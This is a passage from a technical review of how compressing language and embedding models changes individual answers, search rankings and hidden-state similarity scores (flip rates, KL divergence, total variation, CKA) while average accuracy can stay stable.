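| Llama-2-70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| Yi-6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 8.6% | 20.7% |
| Yi-34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 5.8% | 18.4% |

That isn't quite enough to balance the two. If a model got half of 1,000 questions right and changed its answers at the rates in the first row, it would lose 47 right answers and change 77 wrong ones. If a third of those 77 changed to the right option, it would gain only 26 right answers. About 60% would have to change to the right option to offset the loss exactly, which is plausible if the right option was often a close second.

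SmoothQuant changed 29% and 36% of the two Yi models' right answers on MMLU. Accuracy must have dropped too, unless most of the changed wrong answers became right, so these results don't fit the pattern of changes hidden by stable accuracy.

### How common the cancellation is

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects published answer-by-answer results for 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. Each comparison covers one model on one task, and the models range from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median flip rate, as Dutta and colleagues define it, was 12%, and the median difference in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two accuracies were exactly equal in 145 comparisons, but some answers had still flipped in 128 of those. The most extreme case was a 2023 GPTQ model on 198 questions from one MMLU subject. It lost 34 right answers and gained 34, so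 about a third of its results changed, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of 1.

Compression now changes far fewer answers than it did in 2023. The median flip rate was 13.7% for community-made models from that year and 4.8% for a vendor's later versions of Llama-3.1. The median difference in accuracy shrank in the same proportion, so the median flip rate was about five times that difference in both groups. People chose which results to publish, so these figures don't show how quantization behaves in general.

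Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two models are equally accurate, as a test on 20 questions would rarely find anything. Singh therefore recommends an equivalence test. The tester first declares a tolerance m, such as 2 points, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. If the true difference is zero and a share d of answers flip, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is

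n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · d / m²

For a flip rate of 10% and a tolerance of 2 points, the equivalence test needs 1,546 questions. Halving the tolerance would quadruple that number. The example with 700 right answers would pass with only 1,000 questions, because its observed difference is zero and its interval of about ±1.6 points falls within the tolerance. But the equivalence test, like McNemar's, concerns net accuracy, so a model can pass it with a tenth of its answers changed.

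Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. Of the 11 evaluations described in enough detail to assess, 10 had enough questions for a 2-point tolerance. But no source declared a tolerance in advance, and none released answer-by-answer results for the tasks behind its claim, so outsiders can't count the changed answers.

### Correctness agreement

Another way to summarize the same table of answers is correctness agreement, the share of questions that both models get right. It is 65% in the opening example. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, who proposed the measure, show how little accuracy restricts it. If the two accuracies are A and B, agreement can be anything from A + B − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to the smaller of A and B. For two models at 70%, that means 40% to 70%. The flip rate follows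 directly:

flip rate = A + B − 2 × correctness agreement

The definition is sound, but the paper's experiments have serious problems. They cover four models in GGUF formats from 8 bits down to 2. The highest agreement was 68.2%, for Mistral-7B at 6 bits on ARC science questions, from which the paper derives a flip rate of 31.8%. That figure wrongly includes questions that both the original and compressed models got wrong. The paper reports accuracies of 80.8% before compression and 71.0% after, so the flip rate is 15.4% (12.6% losses and 2.8% gains). Most of this is a net fall in accuracy, which comparing average scores would have shown.

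The accuracies themselves also look wrong:

| Model | Perplexity: original | 8-bit | 4-bit (Q4_K) | ARC accuracy: original | 8-bit | 4-bit (Q4_K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.16 | 10.23 | 10.50 | 74.1% | 62.8% | 62.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.31 | 9.24 | 9.35 | 59.4% | 69.9% | 69.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.54 | 6.98 | 7.06 | 80.8% | 71.0% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.45 | 8.12 | 8.35 | 81.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |

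Compressing a model from 16 bits to 8 usually changes its results very little, and going from 8 to 4 changes them more. Here nearly all the change comes in the first step, and Vicuna's accuracy rises by 10 points while its perplexity gets worse. The most likely explanation is that the original and compressed models were tested with different software or scoring rules. Singh found that changing only the rule for extracting the final answer raised one model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

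Rababah and colleagues' main example of hidden change is Vicuna on Winogrande. Accuracy is 52% both before and after 6-bit compression, but agreement (the share of questions both models answer correctly) is only 29.4%, which gives a flip rate of about 45%. However, each Winogrande question has two options, so both models are close to guessing, and two random guessers would differ on half the questions. We can't tell from these results how many answers compression changed.

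### From probabilities to changed tokens

Counting flips uses only the model's final choice. A finer comparison looks at the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The two models read exactly the same text, and at each position t the full-precision model gives token v the probability p_t(v) and the compressed model gives it q_t(v). Averaged over T positions, three common measures are

KL divergence = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) · log( p_t(v) / q_t(v) )

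total variation = (1/T) Σ_t ½ Σ_v | p_t(v) − q_t(v) |

flip rate = share of positions where p_t and q_t have different top tokens

A flip here means any change in the top token, whether or not either token was correct. Total variation is how much probability has moved between tokens. KL divergence weights changes by their ratio, so moving a token from 0.08 to 0.14 counts for more than moving one from 0.40 to 0.46. Neither total variation nor KL divergence can be negative at any position, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel as they do in accuracy and perplexity.

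Two positions with three possible tokens each show the difference:

| | Full precision | Compressed | Total variation | KL divergence | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.008 | changes |
| Clear favourite | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.84, 0.14, 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.017 | stays |

The position with the larger KL divergence is the one that doesn't flip. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between KL divergence and flips on MMLU, but a rank correlation doesn't determine how many flips a given KL value implies.

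Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked this out in detail. For small disturbances, flips should grow with the square root of KL divergence:

1. Compression shifts the tokens' raw scores by an amount proportional to some small number ε.
2. The lead of the top token over the runner-up therefore also shifts in proportion to ε.
3. A token flips if its lead was smaller than a shift against it. If leads near zero are spread fairly evenly, the share of positions that flip is proportional to ε.
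4. KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed. Its slope there is zero as well, so for small changes it grows with ε².

Doubling the disturbance should thus double the flips and quadruple the KL divergence. In symbols, with Δz for the change in the scores, Δg for the change in the lead and ρ for the density of positions with a lead near zero,

KL ≈ ½ Var(Δz), flip rate ≈ ½ · ρ · average |Δg|

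The second ½ is there because only shifts against the leading token can cause a flip, and about half of them go that way.

Felicio tested this on 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models, using five collections of text. Flips grew in proportion to KL divergence raised to a power between 0.46 and 0.58, close to the predicted 0.5. The rule held for KL divergences up to about 0.25, a range that includes most 4-bit models. It failed at 2 bits, where 94–100% of the top tokens changed.

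Total variation also grows in proportion to ε, so it needs no square root. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. In practice, a total variation of 0.05 means that roughly 5% of the top tokens have changed. The definitions don't guarantee this, because although a flip requires a total variation of at least half the top token's lead, that limit alone would allow several times more flips than Felicio measured. The ratio is exactly 1 in an idealized case where only two tokens compete and leads near zero are evenly spread. Real text differs from that case in two ways that largely cancel out. Adding random noise to the original model's scores gives almost the same ratio.

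### Why KL values from different reports are hard to compare

KL divergence predicts flips less well across different models and texts because we average it over positions before taking the square root. Suppose every token in one text has a KL divergence of 0.01, while in another text one token in ten has 0.1 and the rest have zero. Both texts average 0.01, but the average of the square roots is 0.1 in the first and 0.03 in the second, so we should expect about a third as many flips in the second. School arithmetic is like the second text, because most tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

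The number of flips for a given root of KL varied more than fourfold across models and texts. A KL divergence of 0.04 could mean that 2.6% of the top tokens had changed, or 11.3%. Felicio then took pairs of compressed copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often each measure put them in the wrong order:

| Pairs compared | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
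| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence is therefore fine for ranking methods within one experiment. Total variation is much safer for comparing figures from separate reports.

### Nine kinds of disturbance on one curve

The 802 copies came from nine kinds of disturbance: round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, SparseGPT, Wanda, magnitude pruning, quantization of stored attention data, removal of whole layers, and random noise added to the weights. SmoothQuant was not among them. For each model and text, Felicio fitted one curve relating flips to KL divergence, then checked how far each kind of disturbance lay from a curve fitted without it. On average, all nine lay within 5.5%, and all but layer removal lay within about 2.5%. At a given KL divergence, the method therefore makes very little difference to how many top tokens change.

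This didn't fully hold on new text. Before testing eight of the same models on Python code, Felicio registered a prediction that every kind of disturbance would again stay within 5.5% of the curve, a stricter test than the averages above. The prediction failed for all eight models. The typical deviation was 7.5%, and the largest was 43%. The typical deviation was 2.7% when measured against total variation instead. Flips per unit of total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 on code for these eight models but fell to about 0.91 for one of three other models.

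Two methods on the same curve could each flip 5% of tokens and have anywhere from all to none of those flips in common. Singh's comparison of GPTQ with AWQ suggests that the overlap can be far from complete. On Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits, the two methods scored 74.3% and 73.7% on GSM8K, averaged over five random draws of calibration text, but on 17.7% of the questions one was right and the other wrong. If both had flipped the same answers of the original model, they would have agreed on every question. In five of eight such comparisons, a new draw of calibration text was enough to change which method scored higher.

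Equal numbers of flips can also affect accuracy very differently. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8. One changed token in a worked solution may only replace "so" with "thus", while another may replace a 7 with a 1, which can make the final answer wrong.

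Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction. If V of N answers flip between right and wrong, and a fraction f of those flips are gains, then

new score = old score + V(2f − 1) / N

In the opening example, V is 100 and f is one half, so the score doesn't change. Nikolić and colleagues measured 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2, a 24-billion-parameter coding model. Over all the versions, higher KL divergence went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the originals, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, partly because the researchers drew the boundary of that group where the correlation stopped being significant. Within the same group, KL divergence still tracked the number of flips, with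 correlations of 0.94 and 0.55, but it was a poor guide to whether the answers had got better or worse.

### When a flip may be harmless

If the original model gave one option 41% and another 40%, the two were nearly tied, and a user may lose nothing when compression swaps them. Khan and T's results suggest that many flips are between near-ties like this. They tested whether disagreement between the 8-bit copy and a lower-precision copy could reveal which answers were wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best disagreement score for the 0.6-billion-parameter model was 0.684. The 8-bit copy's uncertainty alone scored 0.682, so disagreement added almost nothing. A separate test found no sign that rounding errors were more informative than random noise of the same size.

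Kübler and colleagues object that flips also happen without compression. Computers round the result of every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the same model can give different answers on different hardware or when the server groups requests differently. Kübler and colleagues cite accuracy differences of up to 9% from this cause alone in models that write out long reasoning. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline for how often the original model's answers change when only the hardware or software changes. In Khan and T's experiment, even the 8-bit copy gave different answers from the 16-bit model on 5.0% of questions.

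For some uses, every flip matters, even between nearly tied answers. In speculative decoding, a small or compressed model drafts several tokens and the full model checks them. If the full model always picks its top token, it accepts a drafted token only when the two match, so each flip wastes work. Felicio found that total variation predicted the acceptance rate with an average error of 1.1–2.4%. Companies that store old outputs, or compare a new version of a system with the last one, also need exact matches.

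Ordinary conversation is harder to judge. One changed token can change the rest of an answer, and Dutta and colleagues tested for this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scored out of 10. Llama-2-70B's score fell from 7.43 to 6.80 with 4-bit GPTQ and to 6.94 with AWQ. But it also fell to 7.23 with 8-bit GPTQ, which caused almost no flips, and Llama-2-13B's score rose from 6.52 to 6.86 with SmoothQuant, even though SmoothQuant had changed 9.3% of its right answers on MMLU. Some of these differences are probably about as large as the noise in GPT-4's scores. Dutta and colleagues call flips "only a warning", which may or may not turn into failures in use.

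### What outputs can't reveal about hidden states

Flips, KL divergence and total variation all show that a model has changed, and the two divergences do so even when every final answer stays the same. None of the three measures shows where the change happened. Deleting an entire layer can produce almost the same flip rate as adding a little noise to every weight, though the two damage the model in very different ways.

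A flip doesn't show that any hidden state has changed. Rounding only the output matrix would leave every hidden state as it was but still flip some choices between tokens with nearly equal scores. A hidden state can also change without affecting the output. In the earlier example with the hidden state (3, 1), compression reversed the probe's answer, but all three output measures would be zero.

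## Search results that change while classification holds

Some search engines compare texts using a model's hidden states. They represent each text by one vector, called an embedding, which is often the last token's final hidden state or an average over all tokens. In retrieval, the search engine ranks documents by how closely their embeddings match the query's. The usual score is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

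In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) compressed models and used the same compressed models for both classification and retrieval.

### One model, two uses

The experiment used two image models, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, fine-tuned separately for each of 21 classification tasks, and a text model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Zhou and colleagues reduced the weights to 4 bits by round-to-nearest (RTN), with one scale per 128 weights, and left activations at full precision. They then counted how often the compressed model's first answer differed from the full-precision model's, whether or not either was correct. The first answer was the predicted class in classification and the top-ranked item in retrieval.

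For image retrieval, the model took a picture from a task's test set as the query and ranked the other test pictures by their similarity to it. For text retrieval, it searched four standard collections on medicine, science and finance.

| Model | First answer changed, classification | First answer changed, retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 6.2% | 45.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 2.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, different texts | 4.3% | 33.4% |
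| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, same vectors | 8.6% | 41.2% |

Classification and retrieval are not perfectly matched in the top three rows. The image rows average classification over 21 tasks but retrieval over only five, and the third row compares fine-tuned classifiers with the original embedding model. The last row is the strictest comparison. For each of three datasets, the researchers encoded the texts once and used the same vectors for both tasks. They classified with a linear probe trained on full-precision vectors and applied unchanged to the compressed ones, and retrieved by looking up each text's nearest neighbour in the dataset. Compression changed the nearest neighbour 3.3 to 6.8 times as often as it changed the predicted class, depending on the dataset.

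### When the first result is safe

Suppose compression moves no candidate's score by more than ε. In the worst case, the leader falls by ε while a rival rises by ε, which closes a gap of 2ε. The first result therefore survives whenever its margin over the runner-up is large enough:

z₁ − z₂ ≥ 2ε

Suppose three documents, A, B and C, have scores of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.60, and each score can rise or fall by up to ε. If ε is 0.02, A can fall to 0.78 and B can rise only to 0.76, so A stays first. If ε is 0.05, A can fall to 0.75 and B can rise to 0.79, so B may overtake A, but C can reach only 0.65 and cannot come first. If ε is 0.12, even C could come first.

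This is a worst case, and the order often survives much larger errors. If all three scores fall by 0.05, the order stays the same, because only differences between the errors matter. Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, found the same when they compressed the stored vectors instead of the model. Rotating one set of text embeddings before 2-bit compression made the approximate distances more accurate overall, raising their rank correlation with the exact distances from 0.75 to 0.91, but wrong nearest-neighbour comparisons rose from 5.8% to 8.8%.

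Zhou and colleagues define the separation ratio as the margin divided by 2ε. A ratio of 1 or more guarantees that the first result stays the same. The median ratio was 5.73 for classification and 0.081 for retrieval. The guarantee applied to 85.8% of classification inputs and 3.5% of retrieval queries.

The retrieval figure looks worse than it is because ε is the largest error among thousands of documents, most of which rank far below the top. In text search, the first result changed for only 1.9% of queries with ratios between 0.2 and 0.5, but for 53% of those with ratios below 0.05. The ratio is more useful for comparing models and settings. Across 2,118 combinations of model, task and compression setting, its median had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the share of first answers that changed. The correlation was −0.58 for the margin alone and almost zero for ε alone.

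### Why classifiers have wider margins

Classifiers and embedding models often train on essentially the same loss:

loss = −log( exp(s₊/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) )

Here s₊ is the correct answer's score, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the candidates in the comparison. A classifier includes every class in that sum, so each training step pushes the correct class above all the others. An embedding model can't include millions of documents, so it uses a sample. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes groups of eight candidates in its later training stages. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) looks for wrong documents that are hard to tell from the right one, but keeps only those whose similarity to the query is below 95% of the right document's. Documents above that limit are left out because they might be correct answers that nobody has labelled, so training never pushes the right document away from them.

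The loss also does little to separate wrong answers from one another. The classifiers that kept the same first answer for 94–97% of inputs kept the same top five classes for only 28–47%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in CLIP, a model that matches captions with images. Compression changed the larger CLIP model's first result 10.9% of the time when that result had originally been correct, and 45.1% of the time when it had been wrong.

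Training can't be the whole explanation, though. The image models in the main experiment had learned only to classify, so training on sampled documents can't explain their 42–46%. A large collection of similar items will contain near-ties no matter how the model was trained. When Zhou and colleagues increased one image collection from 1,000 to 19,850 pictures of the same kinds of scene, the share of changed results rose from 22.7% to 39.4%. But increasing a collection of financial texts from 1,000 to 57,638 made almost no difference. No one in these studies tested whether training a retrieval model for wider margins makes its results more stable.

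Classifiers can also have narrow margins. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested a small model that chooses among options. Only 4% of items from the model's own family of tasks had a margin below 1, compared with 59% of items from public test sets. The same compression changed more answers on the public sets.

### GPTQ, AWQ and 8-bit activations

Better rounding reduces the number of changed results but leaves retrieval far less stable than classification. These are the shares of first answers that changed with 4-bit weights:

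| Method | ViT-B/16, classification | ViT-B/16, retrieval | ViT-L/16, classification | ViT-L/16, retrieval | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, text retrieval | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTN | 6.2% | 45.5% | 2.9% | 42.1% | 33.4% | 21.3% |
| AWQ | 6.2% | 43.6% | 3.0% | 41.4% | 29.1% | 17.0% |
| GPTQ | 2.9% | 33.1% | 1.4% | 29.9% | 23.1% | 15.7% |

AWQ barely helps the image models. GPTQ prevents about half the changes in classification but only a little over a quarter of those in retrieval, so the ratio of retrieval changes to classification changes grows. Its text results may somewhat overstate its benefit, because its calibration documents came from the collections that the model then searched. At 3 bits, ViT-L/16's classification accuracy was 55.5% with RTN and 88.6% with GPTQ, which is about the same as at 4 bits, but 57.8% of the GPTQ model's first retrieval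 results still differed from the original's.

Rounding activations to 8 bits did more harm to retrieval than rounding weights to 4. With RTN for the weights, the averages over 53 classification and 112 retrieval settings were:

| Weights and activations | Classification changed | Retrieval changed |
|---|---|---|
| W8A16 | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| W4A16 | 4.5% | 29.8% |
| W8A8 | 6.5% | 52.6% |
| W4A8 | 8.7% | 60.1% |

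Zhou and colleagues used one fixed activation scale for each layer's whole input, a crude scheme that doesn't account for outlier channels. They didn't test SmoothQuant or a separate scale for each token, so the W8A8 row doesn't show how well those methods would work.

### Changed results and worse results

The usual measure of search quality is nDCG@10. Each relevant document in the top ten adds its relevance grade divided by log₂(rank + 1), and the total is divided by the highest total possible for that query. If a query has one relevant document, the score is 1 when that document ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second and 0.29 when it ranks tenth. A document that slips from first to second place therefore still adds most of what it did before, and a gain on another query can cancel the loss in the average.

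Zhou and colleagues compare the fall in average nDCG@10 under 4-bit RTN with the share of queries that lost a relevant first result, out of those that had one:

| Model | Relative change in nDCG@10 | Relevant first result lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | −7.5% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | −3.1% | 15.6% |
| BGE-large | −2.7% | 16.0% |
| E5-large-v2 | −7.6% | 18.6% |

The last column may be too high. Elsewhere, the paper gives an average loss of 8.5% over six models, including these four, on the same collections with the same rounding. The losses listed here for these four would alone bring that average to at least 12%, so the column and the average can't both be right if they measure the same thing.

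Zhou and colleagues also write that most changed results are worse, because 66% of the changes they counted replaced a relevant document with one not marked relevant. But they counted only changes where the original first result was relevant, and those couldn't have improved by this measure. Of all the changes at 4 bits, 14.6% lost a relevant document, 11.5% gained one and 7.1% replaced one relevant document with another. The other 66.8% were changes between documents that nobody had judged for relevance.

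The count is cleaner for CLIP because each caption has one correct image. With 4-bit weights, the larger CLIP model changed its first result for 24.6% of captions. The correct image dropped out of first place for 6.5% of captions and moved into first place for 5.7%, so the share of captions with the correct image first fell only from 59.8% to 59.1%. In the smaller CLIP model, that share fell from 50.1% to 41.9%, so the damage was visible in the ordinary score.

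Han (2026), in *Where Post-Training Quantization Breaks Text Embedders*, found much less harm at 4 bits with a finer grid, which had one scale and one offset for every 16 weights. Compression replaced 13–22% of the top ten documents, but average nDCG@10 fell by less than a point for every model. Of the documents that dropped out, 97.8% were not relevant, partly because most documents in a top ten are irrelevant anyway. Relevant documents also stayed in the top ten more often (94–97%) than documents overall (78–87%).

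Compression can also make reward models, which score possible answers so that a system can pick the best, favor a different but equally good candidate. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, used reward models to choose among 64 solutions to each mathematics problem. Compressing a reward model to 4 bits changed the chosen solution for 15–66% of problems, depending on the model and method, but changed the final answer for only 3–10%.

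Retrieving a different document can still change the final answer. Zhou and colleagues built a question-answering system in which a compressed Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B encoded the query and a full-precision language model answered from five retrieved passages. With RTN, 731 of 2,255 answers changed. Of these, 106 went from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right, and accuracy fell from 42.7% to 41.2%. Ordinary updates to a search index have a similar but smaller effect. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning (2026) added documents to an index. Answers changed 6 to 10 percentage points more often than they did across repeated runs alone, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

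In that system, the full-precision model produced the document vectors and the compressed model produced the query vectors, so the two no longer matched exactly. In text search, this mixture still changed 3 to 10 points fewer first results than using the compressed model for both. For ViT-L/16, it changed up to 6.5 points more.

### Checking single answers without labels

A compressed model in use has no original beside it, so nobody can see which answers have changed. Its own margin gives some indication, and Zhou and colleagues turn that into a test:

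1. Run both models on n unlabelled inputs. For each input, take the compressed model's first choice and find the most that compression raised its score relative to any other candidate. Call this S.
2. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Sort the values of S from smallest to largest, and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. In use, accept the compressed model's answer if its margin is at least the threshold.

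With 999 inputs and α at 10%, the threshold is the 900th smallest value. (The paper says "largest", which would make the threshold far too low.) If compression has changed the first answer, the new first answer leads only because the scores changed, so its margin must be smaller than S. A changed answer can therefore pass only if S is above the threshold, which happens for at most 10% of inputs. This 10% limit holds only if the inputs in use resemble those in step 1.

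At that setting, the test accepted 85.2% of ViT-B/16's classifications, and 1.5% of the accepted answers had changed. In text search it accepted only 11.3% of queries. None of those had a different first result, so the test was safe for search, but it was not much use because it also rejected most of the queries whose first result was still the same.

For classification, a simpler rule works well. Sending the quarter of inputs with the smallest margins to the full-precision model recovered 85–93% of the accuracy lost to compression. If the compressed model is 4.5 times as fast, running it on every input and the full model on a quarter of them takes 1/4.5 + 0.25, or about 47%, of the time needed to run the full model on everything.

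### Giving sensitive layers more bits

Too many search queries have small margins for that to work in retrieval, so Zhou and colleagues try to protect the margins before deployment. They round one layer at a time to 3 bits, leave the rest at full precision, and measure how far the margin between the original top two documents moves on 128 sample queries. The layers with the most movement per weight get 4 bits and the others get 3, for an average of 3.5. Over six text models and four collections, with RTN, the results were:

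| Allocation | First result changed | Relevant document ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits everywhere | 61.0% | 35.1% |
| 3.5 bits, by size of weight error | 43.1% | 46.0% |
| 3.5 bits, by movement of the margin | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| 4 bits everywhere | 23.3% | 50.5% |

Half an extra bit, allocated by margin, gave 73% of the stability that a full extra bit would. The figure was between 60% and 73% with the other five rounding methods. Allocating by weight error, a common approach, gave 47.5% with round-to-nearest (RTN), slightly less than the 49.3% from choosing layers at random. Weight error was almost unrelated to how far a layer moved the margin.

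Protecting selected layers may gain nothing once every layer has 4 bits and a fine grid. Han found that in that setting, rounding only the attention weights, only the feed-forward weights or only the token vectors lowered nDCG@10 by at most about one point. At 3 bits the drops were larger, and the sensitive part was the feed-forward weights in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B but the attention weights in BGE-M3. A rule learned on one model may therefore protect the wrong layers in another.

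Developers who have the resources for more training can also train a compressed model to reproduce the full-precision model's output, as was done for the 4-bit versions of *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026).

### Near-ties and lost information

A tiny shift in the vectors can swap two nearly tied documents, so a changed first result doesn't show that the vectors have lost information. In the strictest comparison, 41.2% of nearest neighbours changed, but the probe trained on full-precision vectors still gave the same class for 91.4% of texts. The vectors therefore still held most of the information about class in a form that probe could use. Finer distinctions within a class may have been lost, but neither figure can distinguish that loss from swaps between nearly tied documents.

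At 2 bits, some models lose most of their ability to retrieve relevant documents. In Han's tests, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B kept only 1.3% of its nDCG@10, and almost none of its relevant documents stayed in the top ten. EmbeddingGemma-300M kept 65.9%, even though its relative weight error was slightly larger. Han found that rounding the token vectors was not the main cause of the collapse, and that the way each model combines its tokens into one vector didn't fully explain it either. The reason EmbeddingGemma-300M held up better is still unknown.

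## Similarity scores between the hidden states of the two models

If the original and compressed models read the same text, every token has two hidden states at each layer, one from each model. The simplest way to compare them is cosine similarity. For a token with hidden state h in the full-precision model and h′ in the compressed one, it is

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Cosine similarity ignores length, so doubling every number in h′ changes nothing. It doesn't ignore rotation, because it compares the first number in h with the first number in h′, the second with the second, and so on.

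The other common score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares two whole sets of hidden states. Stack the hidden states of n tokens as the rows of a matrix X for the original model and Y for the compressed one, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. We get the same number by making a table for each model of the dot products between every pair of tokens and taking the cosine similarity of the two tables. CKA is therefore high if the tokens have the same arrangement relative to one another in both models. It stays the same if all the hidden states rotate together, shift by the same vector or grow by the same factor. It also works for models with hidden states of different sizes, and became a standard tool for comparing networks after *Similarity of Neural Network Representations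 Revisited* (2019).

Ignoring rotation makes sense for two separately trained networks, whose coordinates need not match. It is riskier for a compressed model that has to work with tools built for the original. In the earlier example, where compression flipped the sign of a hidden state's second number for every input, CKA would be exactly 1 because a reflection preserves all the dot products, yet the old probe would be wrong every time. Cosine similarity would detect the change, falling to 0.8 for the hidden state (3, 1).

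### An erased property and a score of 0.99995

CKA can also be close to 1 when compression has erased information completely. Suppose hidden states have two independent numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and the property of interest depends only on the second. Compression leaves the first number alone and sets the second to zero. Leaving out the factor for the number of tokens, which cancels, the parts of the formula are

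- XᵀX has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so its norm is √(100² + 1²) = √10,001
- YᵀY has 100 and 0, so its norm is 100
- YᵀX also has 100 and 0, so its squared norm is 10,000

CKA = 10,000 / (100 × √10,001) = 0.99995

Compression erased the only dimension with a variance of 1, so no probe could recover the property it encoded from Y, the compressed model's hidden states. CKA still rounds to 1.00. If compression had erased a thousand such dimensions, CKA would still be 0.95.

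The score is so high because CKA squares the variances. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that a disturbance to one component affects CKA in proportion to the square of that component's variance. For a related score, normalized Bures similarity, the effect is proportional to the variance itself. In the two-number example, this score would be 0.995, which is a hundred times further from 1 than the CKA score but still high enough that few people would be concerned.

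Ding, Denain and Steinhardt found the same weakness in BERT, an older language model from Google, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They deleted the principal components of its last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, and trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using what was left. They counted a change as detected once it exceeded the usual difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting points. CKA reached that threshold only when 97% of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of hidden states as close as possible to the other and measures the remaining gap, reached its threshold with about 85% gone, when accuracy was 70%. A compressed model should be much closer to its original than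 two separately trained models are to each other, so compression calls for a stricter threshold, which would have let both measures detect the loss earlier.

### Very large activations

In some language models, the variance ratio is well above 100 to 1. Besides the outlier channels that make activations hard to quantize, many models have a few "massive activations", which are far larger than everything else in the hidden state. According to *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), they appear within the first few layers, stay almost unchanged through the rest of the network and act like fixed bias terms, and the model collapses without them.

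Some models have much larger hidden-state values than others. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with large values in their middle layers, one or two principal components accounted for 50–90% of the variance in those layers. Models without such large values needed hundreds of components to account for that much variance.

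Suppose that in both the original and the compressed model, one token in a thousand has a value of 8,000 in one dimension, and the other 1,535 dimensions each have a variance of 1. Those rare tokens give that one dimension a variance of about 64,000. Compression could replace the other 1,535 dimensions with unrelated noise, and CKA would still be above 0.9999.

Cosine similarity has a related problem if researchers average a text's token vectors before comparing them. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores of about 1.000 for almost any two words, including random pairs, because one early token dominated the average. The researchers had to leave out the first token to get usable scores.

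The clearest example comes from research on distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B before any such training. CKA between their middle layers was 0.99, although the small model scored 24.5% on MATH-500 and the large one 82.9%. A few dimensions with very large values produced most of that similarity. *LastOPD* also mapped the student's hidden states to the teacher's size and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which fell from 0.88 to 0.29 when those dimensions were masked. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) compared Pythia models of two sizes and found that CKA was close to 1.0 between almost any two of the middle layers, so it couldn't be used to tell which layers corresponded.

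### Low scores without damage

CKA can also fall when nothing useful has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving some of the points in a set far enough in one direction drives CKA between the old and new sets down to a limit proportional to

ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of points in the smaller group. If one point in 10,000 moves, that factor is about 0.0001. In the hidden states of an image classifier, moving a single point far enough did bring CKA close to zero. So did moving a whole class in a direction that kept it just as easy to separate from the others, even though the same linear classifier still worked on both sets with over 90% accuracy.

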